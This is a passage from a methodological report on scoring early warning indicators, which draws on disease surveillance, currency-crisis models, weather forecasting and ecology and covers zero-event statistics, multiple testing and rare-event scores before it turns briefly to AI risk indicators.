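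These assumptions might change which type of algorithm looks better. In *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) found that methods needing little historical data were as sensitive and specific as those needing three to five years. But on the real counts from King County, the regression with three years of data beat all the methods with short histories. The two studies tested different algorithms and outbreaks, so the use of simulated counts may not explain the difference. Still, a health department choosing an algorithm should give more weight to tests on its own records than to tests on simulated counts.

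The false-alarm ratio is even less transferable, because it depends on the base rate of outbreaks, which the analyst chooses. In the tests by Bédubourg and Le Strat, 6.2% of weeks belonged to an outbreak, so their ratios would be higher for a rare disease.

Some researchers try to make the outbreaks more realistic by simulating how a disease spreads from person to person. *in silico Surveillance* used this approach to test six surveillance systems and found detection rates from 21% to 95%. It also found that the location of the reporting sites can matter more than the share of cases they cover. But Mandl and colleagues warn that detailed models take a lot of work and rest on many assumptions. For an anthrax release, the analyst would have to model the weather, the number of susceptible people and what they do when they fall ill.

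*Evaluating the Performance of Syndromic Surveillance System using High-fidelity Outbreak Simulations* proposes building simulations from real outbreaks, because results generalize less well when simulated outbreaks differ from real ones. This helps with familiar diseases, but an attack may not resemble an earlier event. Jackson and colleagues took the shape of their simulated bioweapon outbreak from Sverdlovsk, where the anthrax spread through the air. The 2001 anthrax letters exposed a few people in each of several places, so a single county might have had one or two cases, fewer than in the smallest outbreak Jackson and colleagues tested. Analysts can add more kinds of outbreak, but only kinds that somebody has thought of. The same limit applies when researchers plant failures in AI models.

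### Comparisons with real outbreaks

Simulated scores are hard to check against real outbreaks because real data rarely come with agreed starting dates. In *Bayesian spatio-temporal modelling for infectious disease outbreak detection*, Adeoye and Didelot (2025) tested a new model on simulated outbreaks, which it detected, and then applied it to meningococcal disease in 28 European countries. The model identified outbreaks in several countries, but its hit rate there can't be calculated without an independent list of real outbreaks.

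Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025) made such a list for COVID-19 in Germany in *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*. They wanted to evaluate warning systems that use data they considered too complex to simulate, such as people's movements. They applied three methods to the full record of confirmed cases to find periods that looked like outbreaks, and marked a day as part of an outbreak if at least two methods agreed. They then scored EARS C1 and a machine-learning model trained on these labels.

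| Data | Detector | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Detected within five days | Average days to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole country** | Machine learning | 20% | 92% | 89% | 1.5 |
| **Whole country** | EARS C1 | 1% | 85% | 56% | 4.7 |
| **Counties** | Machine learning | 20% | 73% | 63% | 3.0 |
| **Counties** | EARS C1 | 2% | 69% | 64% | 4.2 |

Hicketier and colleagues conclude that the trained models outperform the traditional algorithms. The false-alarm rates make this less convincing, especially for counties, where EARS C1 detected as many outbreaks within five days with about a tenth of the false alarms. They also trained the machine-learning model on the same kind of labels they used to score it, which gave it an advantage.

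In the German national data, C1 signalled during 85% of outbreaks but on only 17% of outbreak days. In the simulations by Bédubourg and Le Strat, it signalled during 66% of outbreaks but in only 26% of outbreak weeks. In both tests, C1 often signalled once and then stopped, probably because a growing outbreak soon raises the recent average that C1 uses for comparison. The simulations reproduced this pattern, but the percentages are not comparable, because one test used daily data and the other weekly data, and national waves of COVID-19 were much larger than most simulated outbreaks.

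Success with COVID-19 is also weak evidence of success with a rarer disease. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a review that pools studies of surveillance systems, reports a detection rate of about 85% for respiratory diseases but only 30% for Ebola.

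## Records of warning systems in live use

Economists usually know which crises happened before they choose their indicators, even when they hold back data for a back-test. A stricter test uses events that came after they had fixed the indicators and the definition of a crisis. Such tests are rarer because researchers tend to revise their models after each crisis.

### The Asian crisis of 1997

Berg and Pattillo tested how well three models designed before 1997 would have predicted the Asian crisis if used in late 1996. Only one, the signals method of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, did better than guesswork. That method converts the weighted count of indicators that are signalling into a probability of a crisis within 24 months.

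Berg and Pattillo set the thresholds on data up to April 1995 and tested them on the next 20 months in 23 countries. The noise-to-signal ratios and false-alarm rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Alarm when the probability exceeds | Hit rate, by months | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 4% | 0.3% | 17% | 0.07 |
| **25%** | 25% | 15% | 63% | 0.61 |
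| **25%, with two more indicators** | 32% | 17% | 60% | 0.55 |

At the 25% threshold, a crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm. An official using the model would therefore have had some reason to look more closely at a country after an alarm, but little reason to relax when there was none. The 50% threshold had by far the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, but it missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

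A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the alarms were uninformative, but it probably overstates the evidence, because the 460 readings come from only 23 countries and each country's reading changes little from month to month.

The two extra indicators were the current account balance (roughly, a country's trade balance plus its income from abroad) and the level of broad money relative to reserves. Economists already considered both important before 1997, but Berg and Pattillo added them afterwards, so the third row is not a pure test of a model fixed in advance.

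The model's ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.54 with their ranking by actual crisis severity. It placed South Korea fourth out of 23, but Thailand, where the crisis began, 16th and Indonesia 18th. Reinhart and colleagues later ran a test that included indicators they had added because of the crisis, and Thailand came third out of 20. The countries and weights also differed, but hindsight may explain much of Thailand's higher rank.

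The Philippines and Brazil topped the model's list. Berg and Pattillo treat the Philippines as a country without a crisis because pressure on its currency did not reach their cut-off, but Reinhart and colleagues count it as a crisis country. Brazil's crisis came in 1999, too late for the 24-month window, so the model's 1996 alarms for Brazil counted as false.

### Models in use at banks and the IMF

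By 2000, according to Edison, the IMF's management was informally receiving results from a five-variable model that Berg, Pattillo and other IMF economists had developed. The IMF's staff were also tracking models built elsewhere.

Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, reviewed how these models had performed since 1999. One long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' currency-risk scores. The evidence on a second long-horizon model was unclear, and two private short-horizon models generally did poorly. The reviewers had helped develop the IMF's own model, so they had some stake in the results. *International Financial Crises* (2003), a GAO audit for the US Congress, concluded that the IMF's main forecasting tools, including its early warning system, had not performed well in anticipating earlier crises.

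Crises are harder to predict over short horizons. At a forum in November 2001, Borensztein explained that a country can be vulnerable for a long time before investors lose confidence (transcript in IMF 2016). Recognising that vulnerability is enough for a forecast one or two years ahead, but a forecast one month ahead also requires predicting when investors will leave.

At the forum, Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank described one such model, the bank's Alarm Clock, which estimated the probability that a currency would lose at least 10% of its value in the next month. It had been running since January 2000 and had made about 370 monthly forecasts for up to 19 countries. It raised 48 alarms, but only six falls of that size happened, so at least 42 of the alarms, or 88%, were false. Garber gave conflicting figures for how many of the six falls it caught.

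The bank had deliberately accepted many false alarms. It raised an alarm whenever the estimated probability exceeded about 2.1%, because trading on that threshold would have earned the most money in the past data. By the break-even rule for loss functions, this threshold implies that a miss is about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. Garber said that trading on the live alarms earned about as much as in the back-test. A false alarm could even be profitable for a trader, though not for a finance minister, because a bet against a currency also gains when the currency falls by less than 10%.

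Kristin Forbes, then at the US Treasury, compared the Alarm Clock with models from Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse First Boston. All three covered the same 16 emerging economies from January to October 2001 and used many of the same variables, but they agreed little more than chance would predict. Their lists of the four most vulnerable countries had at least one country in common in only four of the ten months, and their lists of the four least vulnerable never did. If each model had picked its four countries at random, all three would have shared at least one in about 24% of months, or two to three months out of ten for each type of list.

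All three models also showed average vulnerability falling between August and October 2001, although the attacks of 11 September had worsened the outlook for trade and raised many countries' borrowing costs. Forbes attributed this to several currencies having already fallen, which made a further fall less likely. The models were working as designed, but a modest fall in a floating currency may be a healthy adjustment, and policymakers care more about whether a country can still finance itself. Argentina's result is harder to excuse, because its average score fell over the same two months and its currency crisis came in 2002.

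### The crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis seemed to confirm the doubts about early warning. *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013) recounts that Rose and Spiegel looked at 107 countries and could not link most of the commonly cited causes of the crisis to which countries it hit. They were explaining the crisis afterwards, which should be easier than predicting it, and they added that a real warning system would also have to get the timing right.

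Bussière, an economist at the Banque de France, replied that Rose and Spiegel had chosen an unusually difficult target. Their measure of the crisis combined GDP, share prices, credit ratings and the exchange rate, which may all have had different causes. Bussière instead took a currency-crisis model he and Mulder had published in 1999 and applied it unchanged to the last four months of 2008. Its only three variables are the current account balance, currency overvaluation, and short-term debt relative to reserves. Countries that looked weak on these measures generally came under the most pressure.

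Bussière's test is better evidence than a good fit from a model built after the crisis, because he could not adjust his old model to fit the crisis. Lo Duca and Peltonen (2010), in *Assessing Systemic Risks and Predicting Systemic Events*, also report good predictions of 2008 on data they had held back, but they wrote when the outcome was known. However, Bussière chose which old model to test, and a model that had failed would have been less likely to appear in a paper defending early warnings.

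The model underestimated the pressure on Malaysia. It overestimated the pressure on Turkey and Hungary, and Bussière calls these two cases false alarms. Under the definition that Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues use, however, Hungary did have a currency crisis in 2008–09.

### Revised data and early estimates

Live systems also have to use figures that statisticians later revise, or forecasts when no figures exist yet. Many studies described as real-time tests of indicators account for only part of this problem. For example, Alessi and Detken's study of asset-price booms has "real time" in its title but uses revised figures, with a delay to imitate late publication.

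In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (2017), Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues measured the effect for eight countries in Latin America and Eastern Europe. They set thresholds on data from 1990 to 2009, then scored them on 2011 to 2014 twice, once using the figures as they stood in June 2015 and once using the forecasts available in January of each year. The table's indicator is the change in import cover, the number of months of imports that a country's reserves could pay for.

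| Data | Crises signalled, strict threshold | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises signalled, loose threshold | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1990–2009** | 6 of 17 | 15% | 0.43 | 11 of 17 | 61% | 0.95 |
| **2011–14, revised figures** | 2 of 6 | 35% | 1.04 | 6 of 6 | 73% | 0.73 |
| **2011–14, early estimates** | 0 of 6 | 15% | None | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.98 |

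With the loose threshold, the indicator signalled every crisis on revised figures. On the estimates available at the time, it signalled only four and was barely better than chance. Testing it only on revised figures would have made it look much more useful than it was.

The perfect hit rate is not very impressive either. An indicator that signalled at random in 73% of years would catch all six crises about 15% of the time. There are so few crises that the difference between the two versions depends on two events. Part of that difference also reflects forecast errors, which better statistics would not remove.

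The strict threshold had looked much better than the loose one in the earlier data, but it was no longer useful, even on revised figures, and ranked below the loose one.

### Disease indicators in use

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of an outbreak indicator that did worse in live use than in testing. From 2008, Google used internet searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness, one or two weeks before the official figures appeared. In tests on data the developers had held back, the estimates closely matched the official figures. In live use, they missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 they rose to about twice the official level.

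*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu levels in 100 of 108 weeks. Three-week-old official figures gave a better estimate of current levels. Google's developers had chosen their search terms from about 50 million candidates, so some terms probably matched past flu seasons only because people also searched for them in winter.

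Many health departments monitored wastewater for Covid-19 because infected people shed the virus whether or not they get tested. Olesen and colleagues argued in *Making Waves* that the lead time of this indicator depends on what officials use it for and how quickly they receive test results.

An indicator's lead time depends on what it is compared with. In New Haven, Connecticut, in the spring of 2020, Peccia and colleagues found that virus levels in sewage sludge changed up to two days before the number of positive tests counted by swab date, one to four days before hospital admissions, and six to eight days before positive tests counted by the date officials reported them. Most of the six-to-eight-day lead came from slow reporting. If a laboratory needs two days to analyse the sludge, the lead over the swabs disappears, and a city that speeds up its test reports will get less advance warning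 from its wastewater.

Warning systems that combine several sources may give more time. Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues used internet searches and other digital traces to follow 97 American counties during the pandemic, and tested their models in real time. The models often signalled a local rise in Covid-19 one to six weeks ahead, which could be enough time to prepare a hospital. But this lead time is hard to judge without the false-alarm rate, because Covid-19 waves were so frequent that a random alarm would often have been followed by one within six weeks.

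### When officials act on a warning

In live use, officials may avert the crisis that an indicator warned of, which turns a correct signal into a false alarm.

Suppose an indicator covers 100 country-years, and ten of them would end in a crisis if nobody acted. The indicator signals before eight of these crises and in 18 of the other 90 years. The table shows its record if officials ignore it, and if they act on every signal with varying success.

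| | Nobody acts | Action averts six crises | Action averts eight crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crises that happen** | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| **Hits** | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Misses** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **False alarms** | 18 | 24 | 26 |
| **Correct silences** | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| **Hit rate** | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| **False-alarm ratio** | 69% | 92% | 100% |

The indicator's readings are the same in every column. It scores worst in the last one, where it has done the most good.

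Bussière uses the term "impossibility theorem" for the idea that nobody can both predict a crisis correctly and avoid it. He doubts that it applies often. Officials have to believe a warning before they act on it, and warning systems have little credibility, which shrinks further as memories of the last crisis fade. Even officials who believe the warning may not act, because precautions are costly and may be unpopular.

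The effect can't straightforwardly explain the poor results for the Asian crisis, because Berg and Pattillo calculated the alarms afterwards and no government had received them. Governments could still have reacted to the same economic figures, and Berg and Pattillo note that policymakers tend to watch whatever gave the clearest warning of the previous crisis. An indicator may therefore stop working after it becomes well known.

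One remedy is to define the target event so that it includes crises that officials fought off. Edison's crisis index does this by counting lost reserves as well as a fall in the currency. A definition based only on the exchange rate would treat a successful defence as a quiet period. However, Edison's index leaves out interest rates. Boonman and colleagues point out that an index without them can miss attacks that officials stopped by raising rates sharply, as in Argentina in 1995 and Hong Kong in 1997. A correct warning of either attack could then count as a false alarm. The remedy also fails if officials act so early that no pressure builds up.

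Analysts can also record what officials did after each signal and separately score the signals that officials ignored. But officials are more likely to ignore the warnings that look weakest, so this sample will usually make the indicator look worse than it is. Keeping the signals secret during a trial period would give a less biased score, but it would also withhold warnings that might have prevented a crisis.

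A published warning can also cause the event it predicts. If investors sell a country's currency because a model predicts a crisis, the crisis may follow and the record will show a hit. Bussière thinks this is unlikely as long as investors don't take the models very seriously, and says that confidentiality would probably prevent it. When European officials were setting up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for financial dangers, they were worried enough to plan on deciding case by case whether to publish its warnings.

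### False alarms and compliance

Frequent false alarms may make people less willing to respond to the next alarm. Boonman and colleagues list this loss of trust among the harms of a false alarm, along with the cost of precautions. The usual loss functions leave out this effect because they treat each alarm separately.

Loss of trust can change which threshold is best. Suppose a weather service warns of 70% of tornadoes and 70% of the people who receive a warning take shelter, so 49% of those in a tornado's path are protected. A lower threshold raises the hit rate to 90% but adds false alarms. If the share who take shelter then drops to 50%, only 45% are protected. The lower threshold protects more people only if at least 55% still take shelter.

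Evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings is mixed, even for American tornado warnings, which have a high false-alarm ratio. In 2009, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after allowing for other differences. A decade later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of southeastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents also had little idea of what the ratio was, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

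The two results may be compatible. Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, which may depend on things other than trust, while the survey relied on what people said they did. Neither result justifies a fixed penalty for each false alarm. False alarms may also have a stronger effect on officials who receive every alarm from a system and can keep count of the false ones.

### How much of a back-tested score survives

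The two models that failed in Berg and Pattillo's test had both performed well on the data used to build them. Frankel and Rose designed one to predict large falls in the currencies of developing countries from yearly data. When re-estimated on data up to 1996, it signalled 26 of 60 such falls at a 25% threshold, with false alarms in 8% of quiet country-years. Its ranking of countries for 1997 was not significantly better than chance.

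The other model, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, explained 69% of the variation in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's 1994 crisis. With revised data and three more countries, the figure fell to 44%. Its forecasts for 1997 explained 1% of the variation that year. Tornell later made several small changes to the model, and the new version seemed to predict 1997 well from the 1994 data. Bussière and Mulder then tested that version on the 1998 crises, which it predicted poorly.

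Some claims that older models continued to perform well rest on weak measures. Bussière defends the Frankel and Rose model because it classifies 90% of observations correctly with few false alarms. But in Berg and Pattillo's re-estimated version, the model classified 88% of cases correctly at a 50% threshold, and a model that never signalled would have classified 87% correctly.

The signals method lost less accuracy in live use than the model of Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, possibly because it has little to fit, whereas their model had seven coefficients fitted to 20 countries. The signals method's combined index had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.61 in the live period, while three of its component indicators had scored between 0.25 and 0.44 on the earlier data. The comparison is rough because the index has its own threshold, but a combination of indicators should normally do better than its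 parts, so the higher ratio suggests some loss of accuracy.

A good back-test was therefore a poor guide to which model would work next, but the broad indicators held up better. In all three models that Berg and Pattillo tested, an overvalued currency, rapid credit growth and low reserves relative to broad money raised the estimated probability of a currency crisis. In 2008, Bussière also found overvaluation and low reserves among the warning signs, with reserves measured relative to short-term debt.

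## What can be estimated from few events or none

An indicator's false-alarm rate depends only on how it behaves in quiet periods, so an analyst can estimate it without having seen the target event. The hit rate and lead time depend on how the indicator behaves before events, so estimating them requires events. The worked example has 960 quiet months but only four crises, so the analyst knows the false-alarm rate fairly well and the hit rate hardly at all. AI loss of control has not happened, so an analyst can estimate only the false-alarm rate of its indicators.

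### When no event has happened

In a house that never catches fire, a smoke detector without a battery has the same record as a perfect detector, because neither gives a false alarm.

The same is true of any indicator. With *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the probability of a record with *N* independent periods, *k* signals and no event is

(1 − *b*)ᴺ × *f*ᵏ × (1 − *f*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

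The hit rate does not appear in this formula, so an indicator that would catch 95% of events is as likely to produce the record as one that would catch 5%. The record therefore can't help anyone tell them apart, however long it is and however often the indicator signals.

A record without events still limits how common they can be. Surgeons use a simple rule for this, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, attribute to the statistician Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues wanted surgeons to stop treating a complication rate of zero as proof of safety. By the same rule, ten years (120 months) without an event are compatible with a risk of up to 2.5% a month, or about 26% a year.

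### Limits on the false-alarm rate

The "rule of three" also applies to false alarms. If an indicator gives no alarms in *N* independent quiet periods, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is the rate *f* at which the chance of seeing no alarms would be 5%, so (1 − *f*)ᴺ = 0.05. For 36 quiet months, the limit is about 8%.

Three years of data rarely justify a limit that low, because successive readings tend to be similar. Many of the currency-crisis indicators are 12-month percentage changes, so neighbouring monthly readings share 11 months of data. Three years contain only three readings that don't overlap, and three independent readings without an alarm give a limit of 63%.

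The analyst also has to know that the months were quiet. With a 24-month warning window, a month counts as quiet only once two years have passed without an event. After three years of monitoring, only the first 12 months qualify, which gives a limit of 22% even if the readings are independent. If events can go unnoticed, some of those 12 months may not have been quiet.

For very rare events, even an 8% limit on the false-alarm rate is far too loose, because nearly every signal could still be false. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 months (250 years) without a false alarm. Monitoring many countries or systems at once shortens the wait, but only if they don't all raise false alarms at the same time.

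### Limits on the hit rate and lead time

If an indicator signalled before all *n* events on record, the lower 95% limit on its hit rate, the share of events it signals in advance, is 0.05^(1/*n*). At that hit rate, a perfect record would have a 5% chance. The limit is 22% for two events, 55% for five and 74% for ten. A perfect record must cover 29 events before the limit reaches 90%.

A single miss lowers the limit considerably. It falls to 34% for four hits out of five and 61% for nine out of ten.

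The same limits apply to the useful hit rate if the analyst counts late signals as misses. Lead times are harder to estimate. Suppose an indicator signalled 14, 9, 8, 6 and 3 months before five crises. The chance that all five lead times would exceed the true median is 1 in 32, so the analyst can be 97% confident only that the median is at least three months. If the next crisis resembles these five, there is also a one-in-six chance that it will come with less warning than any of them.

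### Uncertainty in the AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived a standard error for the AUC to help radiologists compare imaging methods. With *A* for the AUC, *n*₁ for the number of pre-event readings and *n*₀ for the number of quiet ones, it is

standard error = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}.

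*Q*₁ is the chance that two random pre-event readings are both more alarming than a random quiet one, and *Q*₂ is the chance that a random pre-event reading is more alarming than each of two random quiet ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

The indicator in the worked example has an AUC of 0.78. If its 40 pre-crisis months were independent, the standard error would be 0.044 and the 95% interval would run from 0.69 to 0.87. But those months come from only four crises. If each crisis provides only one independent reading, the standard error is 0.137 and the interval runs from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 1.05, above the maximum possible AUC of 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that such symmetric intervals become unreliable when the AUC is close to 1 or the sample is small.

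More quiet data would hardly help. With four independent pre-crisis readings, increasing the number of quiet readings from 40 to 960 reduces the standard error only from 0.141 to 0.137. To halve it, the analyst would need about 16 crises.

Comparing two indicators takes even more events. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a researcher needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Testing both methods on the same cases would reduce the number, but it is very unlikely to fall to the handful of crises that most countries have had.

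### Choosing among many indicators

All these limits assume that the analyst chose the indicator before looking at the events. If the analyst tried many indicators and kept the best, a perfect record is much weaker evidence that the indicator works.

If 50 worthless indicators each have a 20% chance of signalling within any given warning window, each has a 4% chance of signalling before both of two events. On average, two of the 50 will do so. There is an 87% chance that at least one will, and whoever found it could truthfully report that it had signalled before every event on record.

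A simple correction is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of indicators tried. The third column of the table shows the result for 50 indicators.

| Events, all signalled | Lower limit on hit rate, one indicator | Lower limit, best of 50 | Worthless indicators out of 50 with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5% | 0.1% | 10 |
| **2** | 22% | 3% | 2 |
| **3** | 37% | 10% | 0.4 |
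| **5** | 55% | 25% | 0.02 |
| **10** | 74% | 50% | Almost 0 |

Five events eliminate nearly all the worthless indicators in this example, but the result depends on how often the indicators signal. Out of 50 indicators that signal at random in one month out of ten, about 33 would have a perfect record over five events with a 24-month window.

The number of indicators tried can be much larger than it looks. Coudert and Idier (2017) built a warning system for ten euro-area countries by running every possible model with four explanatory variables. Even 20 candidate variables form 4,845 sets of four. An analyst who reads only about the best model needs to know how many others the researchers tried.

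### The prosecutor's fallacy

A related error comes from testing an indicator only on systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare it to a mistake in a California criminal trial that led to a conviction, which the state's Supreme Court reversed in 1968. An expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court in effect treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match.

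Boettiger and Hastings saw a similar problem in ecology. In theory, a system approaching a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Its readings should therefore vary more widely, and each should resemble the one before more closely, which is called increased autocorrelation. Researchers had looked for these signs in historical records of systems that collapsed.

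To test this approach, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Births and deaths happened at random, but their underlying rates never drifted towards a tipping point. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in a random sample of runs. Someone who had seen only the collapsed populations would have wrongly thought the indicators were detecting an approaching tipping point.

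A population below its usual size tends to recover, so a collapse by chance usually happens through a quick series of losses, which makes successive readings similar and increases the variance.

Boettiger and Hastings do not count these signals as correct, even though a collapse followed, because the populations were still more likely to recover than collapse when the forecast would have been made. In their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they point out that any large chance deviation can produce the same pattern, whether or not it ends in a collapse. The deviations that end in recovery are false alarms, and a sample of only collapses leaves them out.

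A more specific indicator did better in this test. When Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 collapses, none of the estimates showed one. They think this method could still be subject to the fallacy, though, and recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, including those that survive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) examines whether the signals distinguish honey bee colonies that collapse from those that survive, and concludes that they don't give actionable warning.

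Theory can't fully replace such comparisons. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show these warning signs without an abrupt transition. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, describe simple ecological models that collapse without showing them. Telling which kind a system is takes detailed knowledge, which they note researchers often gain only after the collapse.

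Judging forecasts only after disasters also rewards exaggeration, so forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to keep predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared the best possible forecast of a simulated quantity with one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the exaggerated one. Over the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

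### Pooling similar cases

When events are few, the usual remedy is to combine cases. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) uses data on 33 countries over 30 years, with 69 banking crises, or about two per country. The lower limit on an indicator's hit rate would be 22% if it signalled before both crises in a country that had two, and 96% if it signalled before all 69.

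However, the second figure applies to each country only if the indicator works equally well everywhere. *A cautious note on the use of panel models* (van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain, 2008) proposes sorting countries into clusters first, to avoid assuming that crises have the same causes in every country. Four clusters of equal size would have about 17 crises each, and a perfect record within one cluster would give a limit of 84%. But an analyst who tries many ways of grouping countries will find some in which an indicator does well by luck.

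### Starting from a prior

An analyst can also combine the few events with earlier beliefs about the hit rate. A Beta distribution is convenient for this because its two parameters, *α* and *β*, work like imaginary hits and misses. After *x* hits in *n* events, the average estimate of the hit rate is

(*α* + *x*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*).

The table applies three priors to the same evidence. The first two are common choices for someone who claims no prior knowledge. The third might suit someone who knows that most candidate indicators have performed little better than chance.

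| Prior | No events | 2 hits in 2 events | 10 hits in 10 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beta(1, 1)** | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| **Beta(0.5, 0.5)** | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| **Beta(2, 8)** | 20% | 33% | 60% |

With no events, the estimate is the prior. With only two events, the choice of prior still affects the estimate more than the evidence does, and even the two supposedly neutral priors give different estimates.

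*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use what they know instead of a neutral prior or a deliberately cautious limit, because caution can backfire when the figures feed into later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining several cautious limits compounds their pessimism. For example, a lower limit of 22% on the hit rate and an upper limit of 8% on the false-alarm rate give a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.36. If the two limits come from independent data, this ratio is much more pessimistic than either limit alone, because the chance that both limits are too optimistic is at most 0.25%.

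An informative prior is only as good as the reasons for choosing it. Without such reasons, an estimate based on it may look like a measurement but be mostly a guess.

### Scores for rare events

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) showed in *The extreme dependency score* that as weather events become rarer, many standard scores approach zero for almost any realistic forecasting system, which gives the misleading impression that nobody can forecast rare events.

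They proposed measuring how fast the hit rate falls instead. When a system forecasts events as often as they happen, its hit rate for rare events is roughly *κp*^*δ*, where *p* is the base rate and *κ* (kappa) and *δ* (delta) depend on the system. For six-hour rainfall totals at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, *δ* was about 0.21 for the British Met Office's forecasts and 0.48 for a forecast that simply repeated the previous six hours. It is 1 for random forecasts. Setting *κ* to 1 for simplicity gives these hit rates:

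| Base rate | Met Office | Repeating the last six hours | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 62% | 33% | 10% |
| **1%** | 38% | 11% | 1% |
| **0.1%** | 23% | 4% | 0.1% |

All the hit rates fall, but the Met Office's advantage over random forecasts grows from about 6 times to over 200 times.

Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, improved on this score with the extremal dependence index (EDI). With *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

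EDI = (ln *f* − ln *h*) / (ln *f* + ln *h*).

A random indicator scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Unlike the earlier score, the EDI doesn't change merely because a sample contains more events. Ferro and Stephenson recommend first adjusting the threshold so that there are as many signals as events. In *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) tested the index on wind forecasts and found that it also gave consistent results for frequent events.

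These scores help when events are rare but the record is long enough to contain a fair number of them. They don't make up for having too few events, because the standard error of the EDI still depends on the number of events, and the index equals 1 whenever an indicator has some false alarms but no misses. In a record with only two events, one of the worthless indicators that happened to signal before both would therefore get a perfect score.

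### Using lesser events as surrogates

CAWCR describes a method by Ferro for estimating performance on events too rare to score directly. It estimates *κ* and *δ* in the rainfall formula from heavy but fairly common rainfall, then extrapolates to rarer extremes. In the Eskdalemuir record of 6,266 six-hour periods, an event with a base rate of 0.1% would occur only about six times, compared with about 313 times for a base rate of 5%.

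The extrapolation assumes that the same relationship holds for the extremes. A lower cut-off for "heavy" rainfall provides more data but makes this assumption less plausible. In *Verification of extreme weather events*, Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts chose weather that occurs about one day in 50, because higher cut-offs left too few cases for reliable results. They acknowledged that such weather isn't severe in many places. They found that forecasts of these events had improved more over ten years than forecasts of ordinary weather, so progress on common events would have been a poor guide even to moderately rare ones. For events that occur only once in several years, they recommended studying each case individually.

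Any surrogate event, whether a milder version of the target event or an outbreak that researchers add to hospital records, requires a similar assumption that the indicator responds to it for the same reason it would respond to the target event. This assumption can fail for rainfall. Stephenson and colleagues note that heavy rain often comes from storms that forecasters can in principle predict, while light rain often falls almost at random. A forecaster's record on light rain would therefore underestimate how well heavy rain can be forecast. In other fields the surrogate could lead to an overestimate, for example if small failures develop slowly and large ones happen suddenly.

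The analyst can include this doubt in the estimate. Suppose an indicator signals before 90% of lesser events and has a 20% chance of signalling in a window when nothing is coming. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the target event would set it off as lesser events do, and that otherwise it would signal only at its 20% false-alarm rate. Its expected hit rate for the target event is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. Scoring more lesser events would make the 90% more precise, but only evidence about how the two kinds of event develop can change the 50%.

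## AI risk indicators and what must be fixed before they can be scored

To score an AI risk indicator, even on lesser events, an analyst needs a threshold, a target event and a warning window, all fixed in advance. If the indicator's designers also state an error rate, meaning how often they expect it to miss events or give false alarms, the analyst can check the results against it. None of the indicators described below comes with all four.

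### Thresholds derived from a level of risk

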